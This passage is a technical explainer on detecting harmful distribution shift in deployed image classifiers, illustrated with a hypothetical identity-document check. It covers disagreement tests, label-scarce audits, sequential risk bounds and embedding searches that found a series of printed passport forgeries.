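After launch, the program computes φ in the same way for each new batch of m images. It raises an alarm if φ is in the top share α of the 1,000 stored rates. If α is set to 10%, the threshold is the 90th percentile. Unlike some earlier disagreement methods, D3M doesn't need the training images at this stage, so a service could delete them and continue monitoring.

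Suppose the model is 98% confident in its decision on each of 50 images. A label drawn from its predicted probabilities then disagrees with the decision 2% of the time, so a set of 50 drawn labels contains one disagreement on average, and the highest count in 5,000 sets is usually six or seven. If a new camera lowers the confidence to 90%, the average rises to five and the highest count to about 14, which is enough for an alarm.

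In this example, as in most of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the amount of disagreement depends entirely on the model's confidence. They drew the outputs for each image independently and mostly left the probabilities unsoftened, so the chance of disagreement on an image was exactly 1 minus the model's probability for its own decision. D3M may use the model's confidence more efficiently than a simple average does, but it has no other evidence for detecting a confident mistake.

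### D3M's results

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on two image benchmarks where classifiers are known to lose accuracy. In CIFAR-10.1, the shifted images are everyday photographs that researchers gathered to resemble the original collection as closely as possible. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect cancer in images of lymph-node tissue, and the shifted images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. The table gives the share of shifted batches that triggered an alarm with α at 10%.

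| Method | New photographs: 10, 20 and 50 images | New hospital: 10, 20 and 50 images |
|---|---|---|
| D3M | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% |
| Detectron | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% |
| Entropy of several networks | 33%, 52%, 68% | 14%, 26%, 82% |
| Tests on the classifier's outputs | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 24%, 10%, 5% | 42%, 62%, 69% |

With batches of 200 images, D3M detected 99% of the shifted batches of photographs and all of those from the new hospital. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, did about as well on the smaller batches, but it has to fine-tune models after launch, which requires the training data. The tests on classifier outputs, which did best in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, were much weaker here with so few images.

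A team should expect worse results than these. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts in question, which nobody can do before a shift has happened. They also counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, and continued until they had ten such runs. A team can check false alarms before launch on its own held-out images. On a small set of heart-disease records, D3M's detection rate also varied widely between runs, averaging 69% of shifted batches of 50 with a standard deviation of 33 points.

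The evidence on harmless shifts comes from hospital records, not images. Nguyen and colleagues used data on more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. They applied a model trained on older records to each successive half-year of data up to 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, although the data had changed. D3M raised few false alarms with α at 5%, and fewer than the comparison methods.

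A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 performed worse as the share of patients over 85 in the test data rose. D3M detected the larger shifts, but so did every other method. The 14-day death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one, so the change was unusually obvious.

D3M therefore seems useful when a harmful shift makes a model less confident. The image experiments included no harmless shift, so they don't show whether D3M would give a false alarm when a new phone camera changes every photograph but doesn't increase the document check's error.

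### What D3M's guarantee assumes

The mathematical guarantee applies to an idealised version of D3M with two classes. This version searches all models that make few errors on the old data for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model, rather than drawing labels at random. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift deteriorating if at least one of those models disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data than on the old.

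If no such model exists, the idealised method's false-alarm rate is at most slightly above α, and the excess shrinks as the training set grows. If the maximum disagreement is higher on the new data than on the old, the method detects the shift with high probability once enough images arrive. But a deteriorating shift can leave the maximum unchanged, because some other acceptable model already disagreed just as often on the old data. The method then detects the shift about as rarely as it raises a false alarm, however many images arrive. Training a more accurate model makes this failure less likely.

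This definition is based on disagreement rather than error. Nguyen and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the rule linking images to true labels has not changed. A real rise in error then always counts as a deteriorating shift, because the true labelling rule makes no errors on the old data and disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data, as the model makes more mistakes there.

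The proof does not establish the converse, that a D3M alarm means the error has risen. For that, it requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is impossible for any real shift. That distance is the largest change in the probability of any set of images, so the share of images on which two models disagree can't rise by more than the distance itself. The guarantee against false alarms therefore doesn't cover every harmless shift. If the deployed model accepts a redesigned licence correctly but other models that fit the old data would reject it, the idealised D3M could still raise an alarm.

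### The two incidents

The confidence-based estimate can reveal Incident A, depending on how confidently the model rejects the new cards. In the licence's segment, the model now wrongly rejects 68 genuine images a day, 60 of them with the new template. If those 60 have a calibrated probability of 0.68, the average for rejected images, the expected number of false rejections in the segment is about 50. This gives an estimated BPCER of 8.6%, below the true 11.4% but well above the service's 4% tolerance.

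If the model instead scores the same 60 cards near zero, with a calibrated probability of 0.05, they add only 3 expected false rejections. The estimated BPCER is then 2.3%, and the calculation counts nearly all the extra rejections as fraud.

In Incident B, the 16 accepted forgeries raise APCER from 5% to 12.5%. Suppose they have the same confident scores as ordinary genuine cards.

| | Ordinary day | Incident B |
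|---|---|---|
| Accepted images | 19,414 | 19,429 |
| True false acceptances | 10 | 25 |
| Expected false acceptances | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| True APCER | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| Estimated APCER | 5.0% | 5.1% |

The 15 additional accepted forgeries add less than 0.01 to the expected number of false acceptances. The interval for that number, 4 to 16, barely changes, although the true number is now 25. ATC doesn't count the extra mistakes either, because they all score above t. Even if the model gave each of the 16 accepted forgeries a 10% chance of being an attack, the estimated APCER would rise to only about 5.9%.

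A team can therefore use a high estimate to decide which segment to investigate first, but it should not close a fraud investigation just because the estimate has not changed.

### Why unlabelled images cannot reveal pure concept shift

Incident B is close to pure concept shift, in which P(Y|X) changes while P(X), the mix of incoming images, stays the same. No monitoring method can detect pure concept shift without labels.

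A label-free monitor computes its result from the images, using a fixed model and fixed stored data. If a shift leaves the distribution of images unchanged, the distributions of scores, embeddings and disagreement rates also stay the same, and the monitor raises an alarm exactly as often as it would without the shift. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore detect such a shift only 5% of the time, even with a million images.

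*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* shows that no method of estimating accuracy works without assumptions about the classifier or the shift, because finding a classifier's accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier. Suppose two classifiers give different answers for only one kind of image. Knowing the accuracy of both would tell us which answer is more often right for those images, and unlabelled images don't contain that information.

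Real forgeries rarely match genuine images perfectly, so P(X) usually changes a little. The change may be too small for a test to detect, or it may lie in details that the network doesn't use. Detecting it then requires a few true labels or a model that uses different details.

### When models disagree and when they fail together

A second, separately trained model can help detect errors that don't lower the first model's confidence. Suppose one model relies on the licence's green background and another on the printer's bands, the two accidental cues described earlier. The first model would reject a genuine card with the new template, while the second would accept it. This disagreement could reveal Incident A even if the first model rejects the new cards with complete confidence.

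With two classes, disagreement between two models also sets a minimum for their combined error, whatever the type of shift. When the models give opposite answers, exactly one is wrong. If they disagree on 60 of 600 images, their error rates must add up to at least 10%, so at least one model is wrong on 5% or more of the images, though the calculation doesn't show which one.

Two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't put an upper limit on their error rates. If a forger copies the old green background and buys a printer that leaves no bands, both models accept the card and their disagreement rate doesn't change. Models trained on the same images often share such weaknesses, especially if the same software shrinks every photograph first. Five more networks of the same kind would probably accept the card too.

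A model that examines full-resolution sections of the card, or one trained on forgeries from another source, is more likely to disagree. It needs to be reasonably accurate on ordinary traffic, or the disagreements caused by its own mistakes will hide the new ones. If the photograph contains no trace of the forgery at any resolution, adding image models cannot help, and the service will need evidence from outside the image, such as the issuing authority's records or a confirmed fraud report.

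## Measuring true error with few, late and one-sided labels

A document's true label is a verdict from a source other than the classifier. With enough true labels, a team can calculate APCER and BPCER instead of estimating them from the model's own confidence. In practice, labels are scarce, many arrive months late, and most are for images that the model rejected.

### Where labels come from

A document check has five main sources of labels, and each has its own delays and errors.

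| Source | Usual delay | Why the label may be missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Minutes to days | Reviewers see few accepted images, and a good forgery can deceive them |
| Chip reading | Seconds | Many driving licences have no chip, and a failed reading may only mean a damaged one |
| Issuer check | Seconds to weeks | A forgery that copies a real person's details matches the records |
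| Customer complaint | Days to months | Many wrongly rejected customers give up without complaining |
| Later loss | Weeks to years | Honest customers also default, and some forgeries never lead to a loss |

A passport chip holds the owner's details and portrait, with a digital signature from the issuing state. A phone can check the signature in seconds, and a forger who alters the data cannot produce a valid new signature. Detecting a copy of a whole chip takes a further check. But someone with a forged document will avoid the chip reader if the service offers another route. Chip readings therefore supply many labels for genuine documents and few for attacks, so they are more useful for estimating BPCER than APCER.

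Late labels can hide a rise in fraud. Suppose 20% of accepted forgeries are discovered within 30 days and 50% within 90. In an ordinary 30-day month the example service accepts 300 forgeries, and after 90 days it knows about 150 of them. In a month with Incident B it accepts 750, and after 30 days it also knows about 150. A manager who compares the latest month with an older one would see no change. Counting only the forgeries discovered within 30 days gives 60 for the ordinary month and 150 for the month with Incident B.

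### Labels for rejected images only

The example service's reviewers check the 586 images that the model rejects on an ordinary day and find 190 attacks and 396 genuine documents. Because the model rejected every image in this labelled set, the apparent APCER (the share of attacks accepted) is 0% and the apparent BPCER (the share of genuine documents rejected) is 100%, whatever the true rates are.

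Incident B makes the reviewers' figures look better. Fraud in the review queue falls by 8%, from 190 attacks a day to 175, while accepted forgeries rise from 10 to 25.

Statisticians call these selective labels because an earlier decision affects whether anyone learns the outcome. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart-attack prediction, traces the idea in medicine to 1983 work on verification bias. If only patients with a suspicious scan get a biopsy, the hospital never learns how many cancers the scan missed. Lending has the opposite gap, since a bank sees repayment only for the loans it grants. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which every accepted case turns out well, so the observed data contain no failures to learn from.

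The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated a classifier with a true sensitivity of 0.75. The measured sensitivity was 0.63 when cases near the decision boundary were more likely to have labels, and 0.85 when easy cases were.

Corbin and colleagues trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict the results of blood tests, so that doctors could skip tests whose outcome was obvious. Once doctors follow the advice, they skip the tests that are easy to predict, and only the hard ones produce labels. In the simulated deployment, the AUROC measured on the remaining tests was up to 20% below the true value. The researchers warn that a hospital could withdraw a successful model because of such a gap.

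Their remedy is to withhold a random share of the alerts, for example 5%. Doctors order tests for those patients as they would without an alert, and each result counts 20 times (1/0.05) to stand in for the alerts that did go out. The weighted estimate recovered the true AUROC. The method works because the hospital sets the 5% itself and doesn't have to guess why some doctors ignore alerts. A document check can do the same at less risk by sending a random share of accepted images to reviewers.

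### Auditing accepted images

An audit is a review of accepted images, and a purely random audit finds very little fraud. In Incident B, 25 of the 19,429 images that the service accepts each day are forgeries. A random sample of 300 contains 300 × 25/19,429 = 0.39 forgeries on average, and about two samples in three contain none.

The licence's segment has roughly 580 accepted images a day, and 16 of them are the new forgeries. A random sample of 300 of these images contains about 8 of the forgeries, so reviewers now see twenty times as many for the same workload.

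Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how quickly random sampling becomes impractical. To measure an error rate r within a class that makes up a share ε of the traffic, with a standard error of w, a team needs about

N = r(1 − r) / (w² × ε)

randomly chosen images. For a BPCER of 2% and a standard error of 2 percentage points, that is only 50 images. For an APCER of 5% and the same standard error it is about 11,900, because only one image in a hundred is an attack.

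The team therefore has to choose which images to audit. It can pick segments that have triggered an alarm, images with unusual embeddings, or groups of accepted images that look suspiciously alike. It then has to correct the results, because the audited images no longer represent the traffic.

### Weighting a targeted sample

The correction is to count each audited image as many times as the number of images it represents. For each segment,

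estimated forgeries = forgeries found × (accepted images / audited images)

and the total is the sum over the segments. Suppose the service audits 300 accepted images of the licence and 300 of everything else. For simplicity, suppose also that the nine other accepted forgeries all imitate other documents. A typical day would look like this.

| | Licence | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted images | 584 | 18,845 |
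| Audited images | 300 | 300 |
| Weight of each image | 1.95 | 62.8 |
| Forgeries found | 8 | 0 |
| Estimated forgeries | 15.6 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is about 16 forgeries a day, or 0.08% of accepted images. Without weights, the team would report 8 forgeries in 600 images, or 1.3%, which is ten times the true rate.

The true number is 25. On about 13% of days the second sample will contain one of the nine other forgeries, and the estimate will jump to 78. The estimate is correct on average over many days, but on any single day it is either too low or far too high. The team can reduce these jumps by auditing more of the other documents or by pooling samples from several days.

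To turn this into an APCER, the team also needs the number of attacks the model rejected, which the reviewers have already counted. With 16 accepted and 175 rejected attacks, the estimate is 16/191, or 8.4%, while the true figure is 12.5%.

Marchant and Rubinstein automate the choice of images to label. Their program draws a small batch, weights each image by its normal chance of appearing divided by its chance of selection, and uses the new labels to choose the next batch. In their experiments it matched or beat four other sampling methods on six of seven tasks. Every image that could be an error must keep some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for images that are never drawn. A team that audits only low-scoring accepted images would miss Incident B's confident mistakes.

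### What a clean audit proves

If an audit finds no forgery at all, the true rate may still be well above zero. Suppose a share p of accepted images are forgeries. The chance that n independent images contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

No errors in 300 independent cases therefore leaves an upper limit of about 1%. One error in 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

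A limit of 1% corresponds to 194 of the service's accepted images a day. If all of those were forgeries, the APCER would be about 50%, given the number of attacks the model rejects. A clean audit of 300 images drawn from all traffic is therefore compatible with a classifier that misses about half of all fraud.

The same formula gives the number of images a team needs to sample for a 95% chance of including at least one forgery. At Incident B's forgery rate across all accepted traffic, the team needs about 2,300 images. At the rate within the licence's segment, it needs about 110, which two reviewers could check in a morning.

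The images must also be independent. If the 300 come from 100 customers who each submitted three photographs of one card, there are only 100 independent cases, and the limit is closer to 3%.

### When reviewers are wrong

These calculations assume that a reviewer recognises every forgery. A reviewer who sees only the photograph has much the same evidence as the model, so both will miss a forgery that leaves no visible trace. If reviewers recognise only half the forgeries they review, the expected number found in the licence audit drops from 8 to 4, and the upper limit after an audit of 300 that finds none rises from 1% to 2%.

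When forgeries are rare, mistaking a genuine document for a forgery matters more than missing a forgery. If reviewers wrongly condemn one genuine document in 200, a random audit of 300 documents produces 1.5 false findings on average, compared with 0.39 real forgeries. Each finding therefore needs confirmation from another source, such as the issuer. Reviewers who have never seen the redesigned licence may also call it a forgery, and their labels would make Incident A look like a successful defence against fraud.

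Reviewers should not see the model's score, because it could influence them. If two people judge the same images separately, their results can be used to estimate roughly how many forgeries both missed. If each finds six forgeries and four are the same, the usual estimate of the total is 6 × 6/4 = 9, one more than the eight they found between them. But this estimate assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a forgery whether or not the first found it. Good forgeries tend to deceive both, so the true number is probably higher.

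### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Testing for a rise in the error rate every day, as audit labels arrive, makes false alarms add up over days just as they do over segments. With new data each day and a test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%.

If a team adds each day's labels to the earlier ones before testing, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly because the tests share most of their data, but it keeps growing. A standard two-sided test at the 5% level has about a 19% chance of a false alarm if a team applies it ten times to a growing set of data. The 5% level applies when the team fixes the number of labels in advance, whereas a team that tests daily stops as soon as chance produces a bad enough run.

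Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used simulated data to test an ordinary confidence bound designed to be wrong at most 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that limit when they checked it once, but quickly exceeded it when they recalculated the bound as data came in.

One remedy is to extend the Bonferroni correction to all future tests, giving each a smaller share of the permitted 5% than the one before. If the shares shrink with the square of the test number, the thirtieth test gets a level of about 0.003%. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because it does not account for the data the tests share. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, its bounds were wider than those of a method designed for continuous monitoring.

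### Tracking the error rate continuously

Podkopaev and Ramdas test directly for a harmful rise in error and ignore other changes. They call the average loss per image the risk. If a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the risk is simply the error rate. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled images from before launch, and calculate an upper bound U on its true value.
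2. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable increase.
3. After each new label or batch of labels, calculate a lower bound L on the average error rate since launch. This bound must be valid at all times at once.
4. Raise an alarm as soon as L exceeds U + ε.

If the true average never exceeds the old rate by more than ε, the chance that the procedure ever raises an alarm is at most δ, however often the team checks the results. The team can also replace U + ε with a fixed limit, such as a BPCER of 4%.

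A bound that holds at all times may sound impossible, but a betting game shows how it can work. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, start with a balance of 1 and multiply it after each label by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is the loss on that image, ε is here the highest acceptable error rate and λ is the size of the bet. If the true error rate is at or below the limit, the balance is not expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, which is 5% for a balance of 20.

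With a limit of 4% and λ = 2, each correctly accepted genuine image in the licence's segment multiplies the balance by 0.92, and each wrongly rejected one multiplies it by 2.92. At an error rate of exactly 4%, the average multiplier is 0.96 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 2.92 = 1. In Incident A the segment's BPCER is 11.4%. If 7 of the first 60 genuine images in a random sample were wrongly rejected, the balance is 2.92⁷ × 0.92⁵³, or about 22, and the alarm sounds. At 30 labels a day, collecting those 60 labels takes two days.

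Podkopaev and Ramdas took a network trained on clean handwritten digits and used their procedure to test for a 10-point rise in errors on digits that they had blurred, shifted sideways or covered with zigzag lines. Only the sideways shift was consistently harmful, although it arguably bothers human readers least. On small colour photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

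The choice of bound also affects how many labels the procedure needs. Suppose the example service measured its BPCER of 2% on 1,800 genuine images. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any losses between 0 and 1, gives an upper bound of 5.2% with 97.5% confidence. This is already above the service's 4% limit before deployment. A bound that accounts for how little the losses vary can lower it to about 2.7%.

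### Old data can delay the alarm

The procedure tracks the average error rate since launch, so a long period of low error delays the alarm. Suppose the licence's BPCER stays at 2% for 200 days and then jumps to 11.4%. With the same number of labels each day, the average takes another 54 days to reach 4%, and the alarm comes after that.

Timans and colleagues test the error rate at each moment instead of the average. Even so, a bettor who keeps λ at 2 loses money throughout the 200 good days and has to win it back before the alarm can sound. Starting a new test regularly avoids both problems. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts a test at every step and raises an alarm when any of them does. With a new test each day and δ at 1%, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 days. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method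 whose expected delay is shorter for larger rises in loss.

Timans and colleagues assume that the true label arrives after each decision, which rarely happens in document checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive later in batches, which delays the alarm. But the labels that arrive first may not be typical. If reviewers settle easy cases in an hour and hard ones in a week, the error rate among the early labels will be lower than the true rate. The service should wait until reviewers have settled every case in a day's sample before adding that sample to the test.

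Weighted samples cause a different problem. Both methods rely on losses between 0 and 1, but a missed forgery with a weight of 62.8 counts as a loss of 62.8, and allowing losses that large makes the bounds very wide. It is simpler to test each segment separately, on a random sample from that segment, and divide the false-alarm allowance among the tests.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

A second model can label thousands of images at almost no cost, but it makes mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few true labels to correct those mistakes. Their method keeps the structure of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and changes the estimate that goes into it:

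1. Before launch, estimate the error rate under normal conditions, called the nominal risk, and calculate an upper bound U on it.
2. Set the tolerance ε.
3. At each step, obtain true labels for a few images and have the second model predict labels for many others.
4. Combine the two in the estimate below, and average the estimates since launch.
5. Calculate a lower bound L on the true average that holds at all times, and raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

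The estimate at each step is

R = η × P_many + (T_few − η × P_few)

P_many is the deployed model's error rate on the unlabelled images, measured against the second model's labels. P_few is the same measure on the labelled images, and T_few is the true error rate on those images. The weight η sets how much the formula relies on the second model's labels. With η = 0, it uses only the true labels.

Suppose the service has 60 labelled and 540 unlabelled images of the licence. The second model disagrees with the deployed one on 9% of the unlabelled images. Among the 60 labelled images, the deployed model was wrong on 7 (11.7%), and the second model disagreed with it on 6 (10%). With η = 1, the estimate is 9% + 11.7% − 10% = 10.7%. The disagreement rate on the labelled images was 1.7 points lower than the error rate, so the formula adds 1.7 points to the 9%.

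The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, because the team can measure that model's bias on the labelled images. But the estimate's precision depends on how closely the predicted errors match the true ones. If the true and predicted error rates are both 11% and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error with η = 1 is 2.9 points, compared with 4.0 for the 60 labels alone. The team would need about 117 true labels to match that precision without predictions. If the predicted errors are uncorrelated with the true ones, the standard error rises to 5.9 points, which is worse than ignoring the second model.

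Zhang and colleagues therefore recalculate η at each step from recent data, using

η = Cov(true loss, predicted loss) / ( (1 + n/N) × Var(predicted loss) )

where n and N are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled images. A useless second model has a covariance near zero, so η falls to near zero as well. The calculation may use only data from earlier steps, because otherwise the team could tune η to the very images it is testing.

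### The measured gain on images

The main image experiment used small colour photographs with gradually increasing noise. A much deeper network supplied the predicted labels. Each step brought 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images. The total chance of a false alarm could be up to 25%.

| Method | Alarm, in steps | Delay after the true risk crossed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| True and predicted labels | About 760 | About 160 |
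| True labels only | About 800 | About 200 |
| No true labels | None during the experiment | – |

The predictions cut the delay by about a fifth, saving 40 true labels. When the deployed model itself supplied the predicted labels, with a loss based on its confidence, the alarm came at about 760 steps instead of 790.

The gain is modest partly because the combined estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the method has to rescale it before calculating the bound and loses some of the added precision. The gain also depends on the quality of the second model. In a separate experiment on question answering, the alarm came after 509 steps with the weakest labelling model and 450 with the strongest. An allowance of 25% for false alarms is generous, and a service that wanted 5% would wait longer with either method.

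The guarantee requires true labels at every step for some images chosen at random from the same traffic as the unlabelled ones. Zhang and colleagues tried an extension for labels that arrive only every few steps, but between labels it relies on an assumption about how well a substitute for the loss tracks the real one. The method would not work with labels for rejected images alone, because they would correct the second model's mistakes on those images rather than on the traffic as a whole. The random audit therefore has to be in place before the method is used.

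For Incident A, a second model that recognises the new licence could shorten the wait considerably. It would do little for Incident B if it also accepts the forgeries as genuine. The estimate would still be right on average, but only because the images with true labels occasionally include a forgery, which would happen no more often than before.

### Submitting known forgeries

The team can test the live service by submitting known forgeries rather than waiting for attacks. Staff photograph them with ordinary phones and submit them as a customer would. Unlike stored test images, these submissions pass through the camera, the current app and any human review. Their true labels are also certain from the start.

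Measuring APCER with test forgeries takes far fewer images than measuring it with a random sample. If the service rejects all of 300 independent test forgeries, the upper 95% limit on its APCER for those types of attack is 1%. A random sample would need about 30,000 images to include 300 attacks. Ten cards photographed 30 times each do not count as 300 independent forgeries, because a model that accepts a card once will probably accept it again.

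If reviewers don't know which submissions are tests, the team also learns how often reviewers recognise a forgery, the figure missing from the audit calculations above. Genuine cards are also useful as tests. If a member of staff had submitted ten photographs of redesigned licences from different holders during Incident A, the chance of at least one rejection would have been 97%.

The team needs permission to make the forgeries and a way to mark them, so that no test forgery opens a real account or ends up in the fraud statistics or training data. The mark must be hidden from the classifier and the reviewers.

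Test forgeries measure only how well the service detects methods the team already knows. In Incident B, the service would go on rejecting 95% of the test forgeries while accepting 80% of the new type. Test forgeries also don't show how common each type of attack is, so the APCER depends on which forgeries the team chose to make. The team can reproduce the new method and add it to the tests only after an audit or a fraud report has led to a first confirmed example.

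### The case for formal monitoring in medicine

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor deployed AI models with statistical tests whose error rates are known. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. Existing checks, they write, are often manual and sporadic, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices that a model's performance has declined.

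They want hospitals to test separately for a change in the data and for a fall in performance. The performance test can compare the model with its own past or with a fixed minimum, and the results can differ. For example, a model that falls from 97% to 92% accuracy has got worse but still meets a minimum of 90%. They also propose testing whether the pattern of right and wrong predictions has changed across patients, even if the overall accuracy has not.

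Three alternative approaches have drawbacks. Models that keep learning after launch usually need frequent labels, and they change so often that an auditor cannot easily tell which version made a decision. Bayesian methods for finding change points depend on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal methods, which measure how unusual new cases are, assume that the order of the cases does not matter, but patients from the same site or season tend to be alike.

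The strongest objection to their proposal is the work of labelling images, which they list as an open problem. Suppose a hospital tolerates a fall in accuracy of up to 2 points and tests for a larger fall at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, it needs about 950 labelled images from before the change and 950 from after it. At five minutes of a radiologist's time per image, each set takes about 79 hours to label. Testing ten patient groups to the same standard takes about 790 hours per set, and measuring sensitivity to a rare disease would take far longer.

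One way Dolin and colleagues suggest to reduce the cost of labelling is to use substitute labels, such as billing codes, laboratory results, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They acknowledge that these labels can be noisy and become less reliable over time. If the hospital changes its billing rules, the model's measured accuracy may fall even though its predictions are as good as before. Checking a few substitute labels against a doctor's verdict, as in prediction-powered monitoring, would expose such a change.

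The other approach is to label the most informative cases, such as those where several models disagree or the model's confidence is lowest. This can detect a decline with fewer labels when the model's mistakes are low-confidence predictions, but it would leave confident mistakes, like the accepted forgeries in Incident B, until last. A hospital that uses this approach therefore still has to spend part of its labelling budget on randomly chosen patients.

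## Finding forgeries of a kind the model has not seen

A random audit finds a new kind of forgery only if the sample contains one, and test forgeries cover only methods the team already knows. A document check therefore also needs a search aimed at new fraud. Such fraud is hard to find because it is rare and forgers adapt to the detector. But the same source tends to reuse a method that works many times, and investigators can search for that repetition.

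### Rare, adaptive and repeated

During Incident B, about one in 780 of the images that the example service accepts is a forgery, so a random sample contains few forgeries. Investigators may also overlook those few. *When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals fail to detect fake IDs when fakes are rare. Participants matched faces to ID photographs, and the researchers removed the documents' security features or held them constant, so the result may not apply to spotting a forged card. It is still a reason to give investigators batches in which forgeries are common.

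Li and colleagues, the Persona researchers who searched the Canadian documents, distinguish opportunistic fraud from adaptive fraud. Opportunistic forgeries are crude, and detectors trained on past examples catch most of them. Adaptive forgers change their templates and production methods until something works, then repeat it quickly. Suppose a fraud ring submits 10 forgeries made by each of five methods. The model accepts 5% of the forgeries made by four of the methods and 80% of those made by the fifth, or about 10 of the 50. If the ring then uses only the fifth method, the model accepts about 40 of the next 50, although the model has not changed.

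Forgeries also come in series because one maker supplies many buyers. *Indy Man Sentenced to 3 Years Probation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Indiana, describes a man who made more than 30,000 false licences and other identity documents for a website in just under four years, or about 21 a day. Sellers also use dark-web marketplaces, such as the one that *Analysing the digital transformation of the market for fake documents* examined in 2021.

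### Searching by similarity

A search for such series has five steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every recent image, accepted or rejected.
2. Group the embeddings by layout and find the centre of each known template.
3. Look for dense groups that lie away from all the known centres.
4. Have investigators examine a few images from each of these groups.
5. For each confirmed forgery, retrieve the most similar stored images and have investigators check them too.

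Density matters because a novelty score computed for one image at a time also flags harmless oddities. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and a template's centre is at (0, 0). Three blurred photographs lie at (4, 0), (−3, 2) and (0, −5), and three forgeries from one source lie at (3, 3), (3.1, 3) and (3, 2.9). All six are roughly the same distance from the centre, but the blurred photographs are more than 6 units from each other, while the forgeries are within 0.15 of each other.

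Incident B brings 140 forgeries among 4,200 images of the licence in a week. If the forgeries fall into one group and investigators confirm that 10 randomly chosen members are forged, the share of forgeries in the group is at least 74% (0.05^(1/10)) with 95% confidence. Five confirmed cases would give a lower limit of only 55%. The service should therefore send the rest of the group to reviewers instead of rejecting it automatically.

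The neighbour search in step 5 needs a similarity limit, which affects the number of false leads. Suppose the service has stored 90 days of embeddings, including about 53,000 from genuine copies of the licence, and one genuine image in 1,000 is similar enough to a confirmed forgery to pass the limit. Each search returns about 53 false leads. If the series has produced 600 forgeries in 30 days and the search finds 80% of them, 480 of 533 leads are correct. For a series of five forgeries, only 4 of 57 leads would be correct. The method therefore works much better for large series than for isolated forgeries.

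Whether a new kind of forgery can be detected also depends on the embedding. A network trained for a different task may separate forgeries from genuine cards even when the classifier's own network places them close together.

### How the Persona study trained its network

Li and colleagues started from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and adapted it to documents in two stages, using only US documents.

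The first stage was self-supervised, so it needed no labels. The program hid 60% of the patches in each image, and the network learned to predict the missing pixels from the rest. To fill the gaps in a licence, a network has to learn where the portrait, headings and lines of text usually go.

The second stage was metric learning, which trains the distances between embeddings. The researchers used about 15,000 documents from almost all US states, labelled by layout, and kept different states for training and testing. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, combined three penalties:

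- ArcFace loss gives each layout a direction and requires an embedding to point closer to its own layout's direction than to any other, by a fixed margin. With a margin of 10 degrees, an embedding 40 degrees from its own direction counts as 50 degrees away, so another layout at 45 degrees is still too close.
- Supervised contrastive loss compares the images in each training batch, pulling those with the same layout together and pushing the others apart.
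- Centre loss penalises the distance between an embedding and the average for its layout, which makes each group compact. It had a weight of 0.003, against 1 for each of the other two.

Compact groups leave empty space between them, where an unfamiliar group is easier to see. The network is trained on layout labels rather than fraud verdicts, so it doesn't depend on examples of past fraud.

To measure the grouping, Li and colleagues used the silhouette score. With a for an image's average distance to others of its own layout, and b for its average distance to those of the nearest other layout, the score is

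s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

It approaches 1 when groups are compact and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. The averages below are for Canadian documents, which were not in the network's training data.

| Training | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 unchanged | 0.123 |
| Self-supervised stage only | 0.132 |
| Metric learning only | 0.303 |
| Both stages | 0.311 |

Metric learning accounts for nearly all the improvement. On a public set of mock cards, it scored slightly higher without the self-supervised stage (0.693) than with it (0.688). Li and colleagues credit the 0.693 to the model with both stages, but their table lists it under metric learning alone. The much higher scores on mock cards suggest that public collections make the task look easier than it is.

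A small classifier trained on Canadian images used the embeddings to tell 19 Canadian layouts apart, and was right 99.83% of the time. The embedding network had not been trained on Canadian images. With unchanged DINOv3 embeddings, the classifier was right 99.32% of the time, so recognising known layouts was already easy.

### The 276 forgeries

The researchers then grouped the embeddings of 20,448 Canadian documents from live traffic. Over several rounds of auditing, they split some groups, merged others and removed outliers. Three dense groups lay far from the centres of the legitimate layouts. Investigators found that each consisted of printed copies of a different passport layout, and confirmed 276 cases of fraud. Persona's existing detectors and its checks for shared account data had found only 54 of these cases.

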